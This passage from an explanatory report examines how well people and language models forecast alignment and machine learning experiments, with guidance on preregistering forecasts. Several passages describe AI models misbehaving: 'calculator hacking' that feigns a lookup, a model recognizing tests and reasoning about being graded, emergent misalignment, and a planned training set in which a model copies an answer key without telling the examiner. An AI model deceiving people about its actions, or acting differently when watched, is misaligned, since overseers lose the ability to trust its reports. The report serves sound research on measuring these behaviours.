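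The failure of the first hypothesis is more interesting, because assuming no change takes no work at all. Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and that the simulation had a constant bias that mattered most where little had changed. The scoring rule also punishes large errors heavily. For each category, the score was

−ln(probability that the forecast gave to the number of cases that occurred),

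and lower is better. Suppose that 35 cases occur in 100,000 conversations. A forecast that was too low by a factor of 1.5 scores about 5, but a forecast of 1.7 cases scores about 75. One such miss can outweigh small gains in many other categories.

The simulation did make an error of that size when it predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 conversations. The real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had looked something up. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

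The simulation was better at predicting the direction of change. Among misbehaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 84 percent of the time. Where Challenging Prompts also gave a prediction, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the prompts were right 54 percent of the time. Assuming no change gives no prediction of direction, so a company that wants to know which misbehaviors will become more common may prefer the simulation, even though its preregistered score was worse.

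The team also reports that the simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This split is less informative than it seems, because assuming no change must do well where little changes and badly where a lot does, and nobody knows beforehand which categories will change a lot. The correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates across three releases is also less informative than it seems. Some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others, so a forecaster who copied the old rates would also get a high correlation.

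The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, since the team fixed them before looking at the real rates, but the team had updated the procedure after the model's release. OpenAI therefore could not have used these exact forecasts to decide whether to release GPT-5.4, and they are somewhat weaker evidence than forecasts from a procedure finalized before the release. The analyses of earlier models were retrospective.

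### Procedure and judgment

A major advantage of forecasting by procedure rather than by judgment is that researchers can find out why a forecast went wrong. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with people's real conversations with GPT-5.4, leaving only the difference between the simulated and real environments. Most of the largest errors remained. Without those errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that its software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and says it has since dealt with the problem. Researchers can't analyze the survey on emergent misalignment in this way. The experts were surprised, but their ratings don't reveal which of their beliefs was wrong.

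Procedures can improve quickly once researchers know the source of an error. Simulations are hardest when a model uses tools, because the tools' output depends on files and services outside the conversation. In a test on coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, researchers had another model simulate this output. At first, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulating model access to the original conversation, the code and other records.

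A procedure can also produce many forecasts at once, and a favored hypothesis is less likely to influence each one. People still choose the procedure and can revise it when they dislike its output, so it needs a dated record as much as a personal forecast does.

But a procedure can only predict results that resemble ones researchers have already measured. The simulation needs the finished model and is close to a large pilot run, in which researchers observe the new model in slightly different circumstances. Turner's team also had a successful procedure of this kind, a formula fitted to 8,000 mazes. It correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 83.3 percent of 2,000 other mazes, compared with 69.1 percent for always predicting that it would. No such formula existed before the team had watched the mouse in thousands of mazes, so someone deciding whether to start the project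 could rely only on judgment.

A forecaster can start by assuming no change, which takes little work, and use a simulation to find where to depart from that assumption. An engineer who knew that the simulation handled the browser badly could then have distrusted its forecast for calculator hacking, which depends on the browser. Williams and colleagues did not test whether people's adjustments would have improved the forecasts.

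### Why accuracy in social science may not carry over

The larger records from social science would be a useful guide if alignment experiments were about as hard to predict as social science experiments, but there are several reasons to doubt that they are.

Alignment researchers often have no close precedent to forecast from. Forecasters of a replication have the original study, those in the button-pressing experiment had three known scores, and researchers forecasting benchmark scores have a series of earlier ones. For emergent misalignment, the closest precedent Mowshowitz could find was a 2024 paper showing that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests. He thought the paper fitted the new result but did not imply that a model trained on insecure code would start praising Hitler.

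Williams and colleagues' forecasts for the simulated releases were less accurate without a close precedent. When they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of recent ChatGPT conversations, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were still right about which of two models would do better 63.9 percent of the time. Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's data, so they would have to use a source like WildChat.

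New phenomena are a separate problem, because people can only give a probability to a result that somebody has thought to ask about. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a forecaster with a perfect record on known kinds of misbehavior would have missed it. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated search through simulated conversations would have detected it before the release, but calculator hacking is only one behavior, and a fairly common one. A search of this size could miss rarer ones.

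Effects in alignment research can also differ greatly between experiments that look alike. In the experiment by Domingues and colleagues, the same datasets barely affected one model and made another far more prone to misbehave. DellaVigna and Vivalt advise shrinking forecasts toward a modest value, which makes sense for treatments that usually have small effects. Here, heavy shrinking would have improved an optimistic forecast for the first model but made an accurate one for the second much worse.

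As that experiment suggests, the biggest difference may be that results change with the model. People change slowly enough that a majority of the classic studies in the most recent replication market replicated, some of them decades later. OpenAI, by contrast, took only about seven months to release the four models that Williams and colleagues studied. When emergent misalignment was new, the pseudonymous commentator Janus predicted that the effect would be stronger in stronger models, and Mowshowitz found this plausible for the near future. Domingues and colleagues later found no clear relationship with size, and the two newest models they tested were the least affected. Size is only a rough measure of strength, and the training method may explain the result for one of those two models. Still, a forecaster who had learned from the models of 2025 that the effect was large could easily have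 been wrong about the models of 2026.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it correctly identified at least 98.9 percent of conversations from each kind of conventional test and mislabeled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests. In alignment tests, 62 to 76 percent of its responses included reasoning about how somebody was overseeing or grading it, compared with 0.12 percent in real use. A forecaster of an alignment experiment therefore has to predict both the model's behavior and how much the test will change it. People in experiments can also guess what researchers want, but the effect of a test on a model may be different for the next model.

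Alignment researchers have some advantages over researchers who study people. They can run a model on 100,000 conversations, so chance variation is often a smaller problem than in a study with a few hundred volunteers. They can also rerun an experiment with one detail changed, and they often learn the result within days. This gives them far more opportunities to learn from their forecasts than a doctor who waits years for a trial to end. These opportunities help only if researchers write their forecasts down and the next model is similar enough to the last one for the lessons to apply.

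Forecasters' typical mistakes probably carry over from one field to another better than their accuracy does. Machine learning researchers were too optimistic about their own papers, much as clinical investigators were about their own trials. A correlation of 0.77 or a hit rate of 73 percent depends on the experiments as well as the forecasters. An alignment team would need a record of its own forecasts to know how accurate they are, and it should check their accuracy separately each time it moves to a new model.

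## Predicting machine learning experiments: human experts and language models

Researchers have collected many more forecasts of ordinary machine learning experiments than of alignment experiments. The two kinds of work share many methods, such as fine-tuning a model and measuring how its test score changes. The great majority of the machine learning forecasts come from language models rather than human experts, because people who use AI agents to run experiments want to know which of the agents' ideas are worth the computing time.

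### Which of two ideas works better

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) turned published results into a forecasting test. The task in each question was to predict which of two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model (getting it to break its safety rules), did better on most of the benchmarks. Both ideas' results came from the same paper, since experiments in different papers may not be comparable. After students checked the questions against the papers, the team had 1,585 pairs for testing and 6,000 for training.

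For the human comparison, the team recruited 25 researchers who work on language models and related software. Five worked on each of five topics, one of which was alignment, and 68 percent had published on their topic. They spent about nine minutes on each pair. The team compared them with its own system, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the training pairs and connected to a search engine for papers.

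| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.5 on average | 50% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned model with paper search | 29 | 64.4% |

The experts' majority vote was no more accurate than a coin flip. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75 percent of the time, which is weak evidence of shared judgment. Five people flipping coins would agree with their majority 69 percent of the time, because each person's vote counts toward it.

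The best experts' score of 60 percent is not evidence of skill either, because the team picked them after seeing their scores on the same questions. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69 percent right on average. This comparison is rough because the experts' answers were not fully independent, but 60 percent is still unimpressive for the best of five people.

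The model's result is somewhat stronger, because random guessing would get 29 or more of the 45 pairs right about 4 percent of the time. But the model's lead over the majority vote was only seven pairs, which could easily be luck.

The 45 pairs were probably also harder than most. Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset, although they mention only sampling by topic when describing their method. The model did worse on these pairs than on the full test, where it got 77 percent right. Experts might therefore do better than 49 percent on typical pairs, so their score is not comparable with the model's 77 percent.

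An accuracy of 77 percent on 1,585 pairs is far above chance. The model needed fine-tuning on the training pairs to reach that accuracy. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 got about 52 percent, and the other models the team tried did little better. The older GPT-3.5 reached only 54 percent even after fine-tuning.

The team asked each model about every pair twice, with the ideas in a different order, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. A model that changed its answer on 20 percent of the pairs and was right on 65 percent of the rest would score 52 percent. So the scores may understate how well the models without fine-tuning could predict results.

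A model can also score well on such a test by taking shortcuts. Papers usually report that their new method won, so a forecaster could just pick the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their model was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialized idea. On average, the fine-tuned model got 81 percent right where a shortcut led to the correct answer and 69 percent where it led to the wrong one. So shortcuts may explain part of the model's accuracy, but probably not most of it.

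Results from unpublished work would be more useful to a team choosing its next experiment, since published ideas have mostly worked. The model correctly predicted whether an idea would beat an existing method for 21 of 33 unpublished ideas, or 64 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of these ideas failed. If most did, always predicting failure could have been as accurate as the model.

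### How much an idea changes a score

A forecaster can pick the better of two ideas without knowing how much better it is. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, therefore asked for numerical predictions. Three language models proposed changes to working solutions for eight small machine learning tasks, such as recognizing dog breeds or predicting taxi fares. Each model also wrote the code for its changes, and the team measured the new scores. The models produced 288 ideas, of which the team could analyze 269.

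Half of the requests were for ideas that would improve the score. The others were for ideas that would make it worse but that a competent researcher might still propose in good faith. Five language models then forecast the new score for each idea, given the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact change to the code. The team divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task, so that it could compare results across different tasks, such as those on taxi fares and dog breeds.

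| Model | R² | Slope of predictions on outcomes | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

R² is the square of the correlation between predictions and outcomes, and ranges from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect linear relationship). Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.70. That is not far below the 0.77 for economists' average forecast in the button-pressing experiment, although the two tasks have little in common.

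About 43 percent of the ideas improved the score, so a forecaster who always predicted a decline would have got the direction right at most 57 percent of the time. All five models did better than that. Many of their errors were on changes so small that a different split of the data might have reversed them, and every model was more accurate when the team excluded these small changes.

Accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5's forecasts had an R² of 0.94 on the task of recognizing toxic comments but only 0.39 on the task of recognizing dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's had an R² of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. For the dog task, GPT-6 Astra proposed constraining the initial classifier ten times more strongly, as a change that would do harm. Opus 5.5 forecast that this would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00. A forecaster's accuracy on one kind of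 experiment may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

The three strongest models made better predictions with more reasoning. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. These models also seemed to do worse when they saw only the description of an idea and not the code, though most differences were within the margin of error.

The requests for good and bad ideas also measure foresight. When Fable 5.1 tried to improve the score, it succeeded 88 percent of the time, and when it tried to make the score worse, the score improved only 15 percent of the time. It got the direction of its own proposals right in up to 86 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent when it forecast everyone's ideas. Unlike a forecaster, who has to answer every question, a proposer can choose ideas whose outcomes seem clear. Human researchers also choose their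 experiments, so if they are right about most of them, that may be partly because they chose safe ones.

Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models' forecasts are biased toward their own ideas. They compared each model's forecast for an idea with the other models' forecasts for the same idea, adjusting for how optimistic each model's forecasts were in general. On average, models' forecasts for their own ideas were more optimistic by 0.01 standard deviations (95 percent interval −0.06 to +0.08).

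Clinical investigators and machine learning researchers, by contrast, were far too optimistic about their own work. The models had much less reason to be biased, because their instructions didn't say who had proposed an idea, half the ideas were meant to fail, and no model had spent months on one. An AI agent that has worked on a project for days, and still has its earlier arguments for the project in its context, might behave differently.

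### Do the models underestimate large changes?

All five models have slopes below 1 in the table. When an idea raised the score by 2 standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted a rise of about 1.2. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models systematically underestimate large changes, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show the same pattern.

Suppose a forecaster knows that an idea will raise a score by either 1 point or 3 points, with equal chances. The best forecast is 2, which will be too low if the score rises by 3 points and too high if it rises by 1. Anyone who looks only at the largest actual increases will mostly find forecasts that were too low, because those are the cases where something unforeseeable went well.

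To test calibration, one has to start from the predictions and ask what happened on average after each. Bansal and colleagues do not report this slope, but it follows from the two figures they do report. Let *P* be the predicted change, *A* the actual change, *b* the slope in the table and *c* the slope of outcomes on predictions. Then

*b* = cov(*P*, *A*) / var(*A*) and R² = cov(*P*, *A*)² / (var(*P*) × var(*A*)),

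*c* = cov(*P*, *A*) / var(*P*) = R² / *b*,

*c* = 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80 for Opus 5.5.

Here var is the variance and cov the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For a calibrated forecaster, *c* is 1, so *b* equals R². Opus 5.5 has an R² of 0.49 but a slope of 0.61 in the table, so its predictions were too large. Apart from any constant offset, real changes averaged about 0.8 times the predicted ones. This ratio is 0.72 for Fable 5.1, 0.68 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.72 for GLM-5.3 and 0.62 for Kimi K3.

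If the 269 ideas were independent, the figure of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.05. The true uncertainty is larger, because many ideas modify the same earlier solution. The result also depends on the mix of ideas, half of which were supposed to do harm. Still, these figures give no evidence that the models' predictions were too small.

The difference matters when correcting such forecasts. A team that took the slope of 0.61 as proof of underestimation might divide every prediction by 0.61. Leaving aside any constant offset, the mean squared error of Opus 5.5's original predictions was about 0.54 times the variance in outcomes. Dividing the predictions by 0.61 would raise this to 1.04, while multiplying them by 0.8 would lower it to 0.51. The enlarged predictions would be less accurate than forecasting the average change for every idea, which would give 1.00.

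Alignment researchers can make the same mistake when they look back at their biggest surprises. If a team reviews only the experiments with the largest effects, it will find that its forecasts were usually too low, even if it is well calibrated.

### The error that no forecaster can avoid

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they don't know what R² a perfect forecaster could have reached. Two runs of the same training code can produce different scores because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimated how much error this randomness causes.

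TasteVal tests how well AI models and people choose experiments and interpret the results. The participant describes an experiment, a separate AI model writes and runs the code, and the participant uses the result to plan the next one. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the same results as the best human experts in less than half the computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn then took 1,173 experiments from 120 TasteVal attempts, covering four research tasks, and asked several language models to forecast each experiment's score. These models could read about the earlier experiments in the same attempt and see their scores.

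They measured accuracy with a scaled error:

scaled error = |forecast − actual score| / average change between consecutive earlier scores.

Suppose the earlier scores were 60, 64 and 62. They changed by 4 and then 2 points, an average of 3, so a forecast that misses by 1.5 points has a scaled error of 0.5. Jaffe and Sherburn capped scaled errors at 2 so that a few very large misses would not dominate the average.

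A forecaster who always repeated the last score would have an average error of 0.608. Repeating the best score so far would reduce the error to 0.561, presumably because researchers often build on their best result. A language model is useful only if its error is below 0.561, since anyone can achieve that error by copying the best score from the record.

The team repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each, with new random choices in training, to find the noise floor. Suppose three runs of one experiment score 70, 72 and 74. A forecaster who knew the true average would predict 72 and miss by 2, 0 and 2 points, or 1.33 on average. If earlier scores in that attempt had typically changed by 6 points, the scaled error would be 1.33 divided by 6, or 0.22. Averaging such errors over the four tasks gave a floor of 0.211.

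The error floor applies to both people and models, because a forecaster must give a single number before the run and can't tell from the experiment's description or a better theory which random choices will occur. A forecaster may get below the floor on a few experiments by luck, but can't expect to do so on average.

Jaffe and Sherburn report that language models have closed half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the noise floor, which implies that the models' error is about 0.41. If the gap is measured from the better of the two simple forecasts, the models have closed about 43 percent of it.

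The true floor is probably somewhat higher than 0.211, because the team repeated the training and scoring but did not have the code written again, and two programmers can implement the same description differently. When Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, the two results differed by no more than 0.25 standard deviations for 58 of them, but a few vaguely described ideas led to quite different experiments. If the floor is higher, models have already closed more than half of the gap that can be closed.

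The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and Jaffe and Sherburn project that models will close 90 percent of the gap by October 2030. They fixed the curve to end at the noise floor, so the projection assumes that models will eventually forecast as well as possible and estimates only when they will get there.

An alignment team can estimate its own noise floor by running some experiments twice. The variance due to chance is approximately

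average of (first result − second result)² / 2.

If three pairs of runs differ by 2, 4 and 3 percentage points, the estimated variance is about 4.8 and the standard deviation is 2.2 points. If chance variation is normally distributed, even a perfect forecaster would miss by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, or 1.8 points. Three pairs give only a rough estimate, but with it the team would know not to blame a forecaster for missing by 2 points.

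Even the best possible yes-or-no forecast, such as one about a replication, can have a high expected Brier score. If a model would become more deceptive in 70 percent of identical training runs, the best forecast is 70 percent, and its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. That is only slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. A single run cannot show that a forecaster who gives this answer knows everything there is to know about the experiment.

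In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human participants used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A forecaster who learns from unrepeated results may mistake a chance result for a real effect and base the next forecast on it.

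### Forecasts of social science experiments

Language models have also forecast the results of experiments on people, where researchers can compare them with human forecasters. In *Nature* in 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues reported on 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants. The researchers described a hypothetical American to GPT-4, showed it the text that participants in one group had read, and asked how that person would answer the survey questions. They did the same for the comparison group, and the difference between the two sets of answers was the predicted effect.

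The predictions correlated strongly with the 469 measured effects and were about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 in an earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. This fits the earlier evidence that people also find it hard to predict which treatment in a megastudy will do best.

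GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. Its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the study. A researcher who used these predictions to plan a sample size would recruit about a quarter of the people needed.

Bansal and colleagues contrast this overestimation with the underestimation they report for machine learning. The contrast largely disappears if one starts from the predictions and compares them with the outcomes, because by that measure the models also predicted changes that were too large in machine learning. The excess was smaller there, about 25 percent for Opus 5.5, which may be due to differences in the tasks and models, since GPT-4 dates from 2023.

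A language model may also know a published result from its training data, in which case it is recalling the result, not forecasting it. Ashokkumar and colleagues checked for this by separately analyzing studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, and accuracy remained high. In the earlier version, the correlation for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data was 0.90, slightly higher than for the full collection. The model may still have learned from older studies on similar questions, but human experts do that too.

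The machine learning studies used different safeguards against models having seen the results in training. Wen and colleagues used only pairs in which at least one idea appeared after the model's training data ended, and Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new tasks and kept them secret. Bansal and colleagues tested new ideas, but on tasks from old public competitions, so the models may have been trained on discussions of what had worked. Some of the models' apparent foresight could come from those discussions, which would not help with a task that nobody has tried.

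A smaller study, *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), compared forecasts from 119 human experts, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Average forecasts correlated with measured effects at 0.87 for the experts, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, which is only one generation older than GPT-4. A finding that language models can or can't forecast some kind of experiment may therefore be out of date within a year or two.

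People and models can be similarly accurate but make different mistakes. As Bickley notes, Ashokkumar and colleagues found that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone. An alignment team could easily test whether a model's errors differ enough from the team's to help, by adding the model's forecast to the team's average and scoring the combined forecast separately.

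### Predicting which experiments a paper contains

Guessing which experiments a researcher will run is a different skill from guessing the results. In 2026, researchers tested whether seven language models could "autocomplete" alignment research. They took four recent papers and hid every claim except the main finding. A model then proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments, and another model judged how many of the hidden experiments the proposals included.

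A proposal counted as correct if it described the right experiment, even if the model predicted the opposite result, so a model could get a perfect score while being wrong about every outcome. A forecaster might also correctly predict the results of a given list of experiments but be unable to propose those experiments.

The models' success depended mostly on the paper. Together, they found all eight hidden claims in *Model Spec Midtraining* but only two of the seven in *Conditional Misalignment*. Five of those seven concerned one technique, in which researchers explicitly ask for bad behavior during training to make the trained model less likely to show it later. A model whose predictions didn't include this technique would miss most of the claims. Stronger models had no clear advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found at least as many claims as the more capable Fable 5 on each of the four papers.

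This is weak evidence about the quality of a model's ideas. A finding can have many reasonable follow-ups, and a model gets no credit for proposing a good one that the researchers didn't run. It also isn't penalized for bad proposals, so giving it 64 attempts is generous.

To check for memorization, the testers first asked the models whether they recognized each paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 said it recognized one that came out about two months after the model's release. Comparing each paper's publication date with the model's training cutoff is therefore a more reliable check than asking the model.

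Alignment teams need both skills. A team with a list of planned experiments can ask for forecasts of their results and use them to choose which ones to run. But these forecasts can't reveal a behavior that nobody thought to list, such as calculator hacking.

### Alignment experiments are still missing

Nobody has yet published a large test in which people and language models forecast the same alignment experiments. Wen and colleagues came closest, but alignment was one of five topics and accounted for at most 12 of the 45 pairs. In TasteVal, human experts designed some of the experiments and one of the eight tasks concerned resistance to hostile prompts, but only models made forecasts. The simulated release of GPT-5.4 used a forecasting procedure but no human judges.

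In a preliminary study, researchers trained two small language models to predict how they themselves would answer questions in one area after fine-tuning on bad advice in another. The model with 4 billion parameters was more accurate than simple alternatives, such as using an average over other training sets, but the model with half a billion was not. However, anyone who has seen a few examples of emergent misalignment can fairly easily guess that bad advice in one area will spread to others. The researchers also wanted to test more surprising cases, but they could not reproduce any on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

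Forecasts of other machine learning experiments are a poor substitute for forecasts of alignment experiments, because most of them concern scores that researchers were trying to raise. In those cases, a forecaster can assume that better data or more training will usually help. Alignment researchers often measure a side effect, such as whether training on insecure code makes a model deceptive, and may have no such rule. The models that Bansal and colleagues tested also saw the exact code and the current score, while a team deciding whether to start an alignment project may have only a paragraph about the idea.

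A fair test would give the same descriptions and earlier results to the people running the experiments, outside researchers and language models, and collect every forecast before the first run. It would also need simple baseline forecasts for comparison, and repeated runs to show how much of the error was avoidable. With 45 yes-or-no questions, random guessing would often score anywhere from about 35 to 65 percent. To measure accuracy to within 5 percentage points, researchers would need almost 400 independent questions, far more than any alignment team has forecast. Several teams would probably have to pool their records.

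## Writing and collecting forecasts before an experiment

Teams can pool their forecasts only if someone outside the team can tell which ones came true. Most of this work comes before anyone gives a probability. This section shows the steps through an example in which a team wants to know whether fine-tuning a model on examples of cheating at tests makes it give more deceptive answers elsewhere. The team, its experiment and its forecasts are fictional, but the published results it uses are real.

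The team has several thousand training examples in which a model takes an exam, finds the answer key and copies from it without telling the examiner. Each example also has an honest version, in which the model works out the answers itself. The team plans to fine-tune three copies of Qwen3-8B on the cheating examples and three on the honest ones, then ask all six models the deception questions from the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues. Domingues and colleagues also trained models on honest versions of twelve of their thirteen datasets. Without the honest versions, the team couldn't tell whether a model became more deceptive because it was trained on cheating or just because it was trained on exams.

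### From a research question to statements

The team first writes, "Training on cheating will make the model dishonest." Two colleagues could read the same results and disagree about whether this forecast came true. One might compare the model with the original Qwen3-8B and the other with the models trained on honest answers. They could also disagree about whether a rise of a tenth of a percentage point counts, or whether "dishonest" includes flattery.

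The next attempt, "More than half of the model's answers will be deceptive", is precise but nearly worthless. The models that Domingues and colleagues tested gave deceptive answers to such questions 46 to 70 percent of the time before any fine-tuning, so the statement could come true even if the training did nothing. The team settles on this version:

> The three models trained on cheating will have an average deception rate at least 10.0 percentage points higher than the three models trained on honest answers.

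The team chose a threshold of 10 points because it would start a follow-up project only after a rise that large. The threshold should also be hard to reach by chance. If the deception rate varies between repeated training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 4 × √(1/3 + 1/3), or 3.3 points. Chance could then easily produce a rise of 2 points, but probably not one of 10.

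Three to six statements are enough for most experiments. The team writes five.

| | Statement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The average deception rate is at least 10.0 points higher after training on cheating | Probability |
| 2 | The size of that difference, in percentage points | Distribution |
| 3 | Deception is higher after cheating in each of the three pairs of runs | Probability |
| 4 | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is at least 5.0 points higher too | Probability |
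| 5 | The team has no valid result by January 31 | Probability |

Statement 3 is about reliability, and statement 4 is about whether the model gets worse in general or only more deceptive. More statements would take more of the forecasters' time but add little evidence about their skill, because the answers are related. Someone who is wrong about statement 1 will probably be wrong about statement 3 too.

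### Fixing the measurement

The same answers can give very different numbers depending on how researchers score them. In this field, a language model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100, and answers below a cutoff count as misaligned. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports the effect of changing the cutoff while keeping the answers the same.

One kind of training reduced misalignment by an average of 1.6 percentage points with the cutoff at 20 and 6.7 points with the cutoff at 40. The direction hardly depended on the cutoff, since at least 96 percent of the comparisons showed a reduction either way. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes the same pattern across four models and three tasks. The cutoff therefore matters little if a team asks only about direction, but a question about size means little without one. The example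 team uses the cutoff of 30 that Domingues and colleagues used.

The choice of test questions matters at least as much. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original study of emergent misalignment found a 20 percent rate on eight questions selected afterwards, but only 6 percent on its 48 preregistered questions. The team therefore lists every question it will use. It leaves out questions about exams or school because deception in those contexts would be too close to the training data.

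The statement should also name the judge, because judges make mistakes. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), the judging model flagged 85 percent of the answers that people considered misaligned and 1 percent of the rest. If people considered 30 percent of answers misaligned, a judge with these error rates would flag about 26 percent. Forecasters need to know whether they are predicting the judge's figure or the human one.

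The length of training can also decide the result, so a team that can choose the stopping point afterwards can choose which result it gets. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code for 40 steps, it became misaligned. After 8 steps, it had already learned at least 93 percent of the task without any significant misalignment.

The number of runs also needs a rule, because results can depend on the random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training). In the same study, three of the twelve open models became misaligned with one seed but not with the other. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied why small language models sometimes learn a grammatical rule and then lose it. They usually trained three models per condition, required a result to appear in at least two, and ruled out adding seeds after seeing an outcome. The example team commits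 to three pairs of runs and uses the same seed for both models in a pair.

### Runs that fail

Some runs can't answer the question. A model may produce nonsense after training, or may not learn to cheat in the first place. If the rules don't cover such runs, the team will have to decide how to interpret them after seeing whether those runs help its hypothesis.

Li and Sreedhar preregistered 42 predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable. They voided one prediction that would otherwise have counted as correct, because an edit to the training data had damaged unrelated abilities in two of three runs.

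Strict validity rules can also remove the results a team most wants to study. Domingues and colleagues flag a model when its general abilities fall by more than 5 points and its misbehavior rises, because it may have become less competent rather than less honest. Voiding flagged runs would have removed Ministral-3-14B, which lost 6.7 points and had by far the largest rise in misbehavior. The share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 points on average, so a rule requiring 80 percent coherent answers would have excluded many ordinary runs.

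The example team therefore voids a run only if fewer than half of the answers are coherent, or if a model trained on cheating cheats on fewer than half of a new set of exams. It reports a loss of ability but doesn't void the run for it. It repeats an invalid pair once, using the next seed on a list written in advance. A colleague checks validity before anyone calculates a deception rate.

Forecasters can give a probability that assumes a valid result, or divide 100 percent among "yes", "no" and "no valid result". The first is easier to score, but the second is more useful for planning. The team gets both by asking forecasters to assume a valid result for statements 1 to 4 and to give the probability of no valid result in statement 5. Someone who answers 60 percent to statement 1 and 10 percent to statement 5 gives a valid "yes" a probability of 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent.

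### A probability, a range or a distribution

A single probability takes seconds to give and is easy to settle, but it doesn't distinguish a rise of 11 points from a rise of 40. A range, such as one the forecaster thinks has an 80 percent chance of containing the result, shows how uncertain they are about the size of the change. A full distribution takes a few minutes to give and contains the most information. For statement 2, one member of the team gives a full distribution by dividing 100 percent among six possible results.

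| Rise in deception rate (points) | Below 0 | 0–5 | 5–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | Above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 20% | 15% | 25% | 25% | 10% |

The other kinds of answer can be calculated from this one. The chance of a rise of at least 10 points is 25 + 25 + 10, or 60 percent. If the probability is spread evenly within each interval, the median is 14 points and the middle 80 percent runs from about 1 to 30. A distribution is most useful when a forecaster expects either almost no effect or a large one, which a single number would hide. For a yes-or-no decision, it is probably not worth the extra time.

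The layout of a survey can change the answers. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) tested this by randomly varying four features of a survey in which 106 people made 772 forecasts for three field experiments in Africa.

| Feature | Versions | Average forecast (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size in an example shown first | 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.16 or 0.17 |
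| Units | Original units or standard deviations | 0.16 or 0.17 |
| Way of answering | Typed number or slider | 0.16 or 0.17 |
| Ends of the slider | ±0.5 or ±1.0 | 0.12 or 0.21 |

Only changing the ends of the slider clearly affected the forecasts. Just one person using the narrow slider chose its maximum, so it did not simply cut off high answers. People may have taken the ends as a hint about which effects were plausible. The intervals in a distribution could have the same influence, though the pilot did not test them. A team should at least use the same limits for similar experiments, because changing the limits may change the forecasts.

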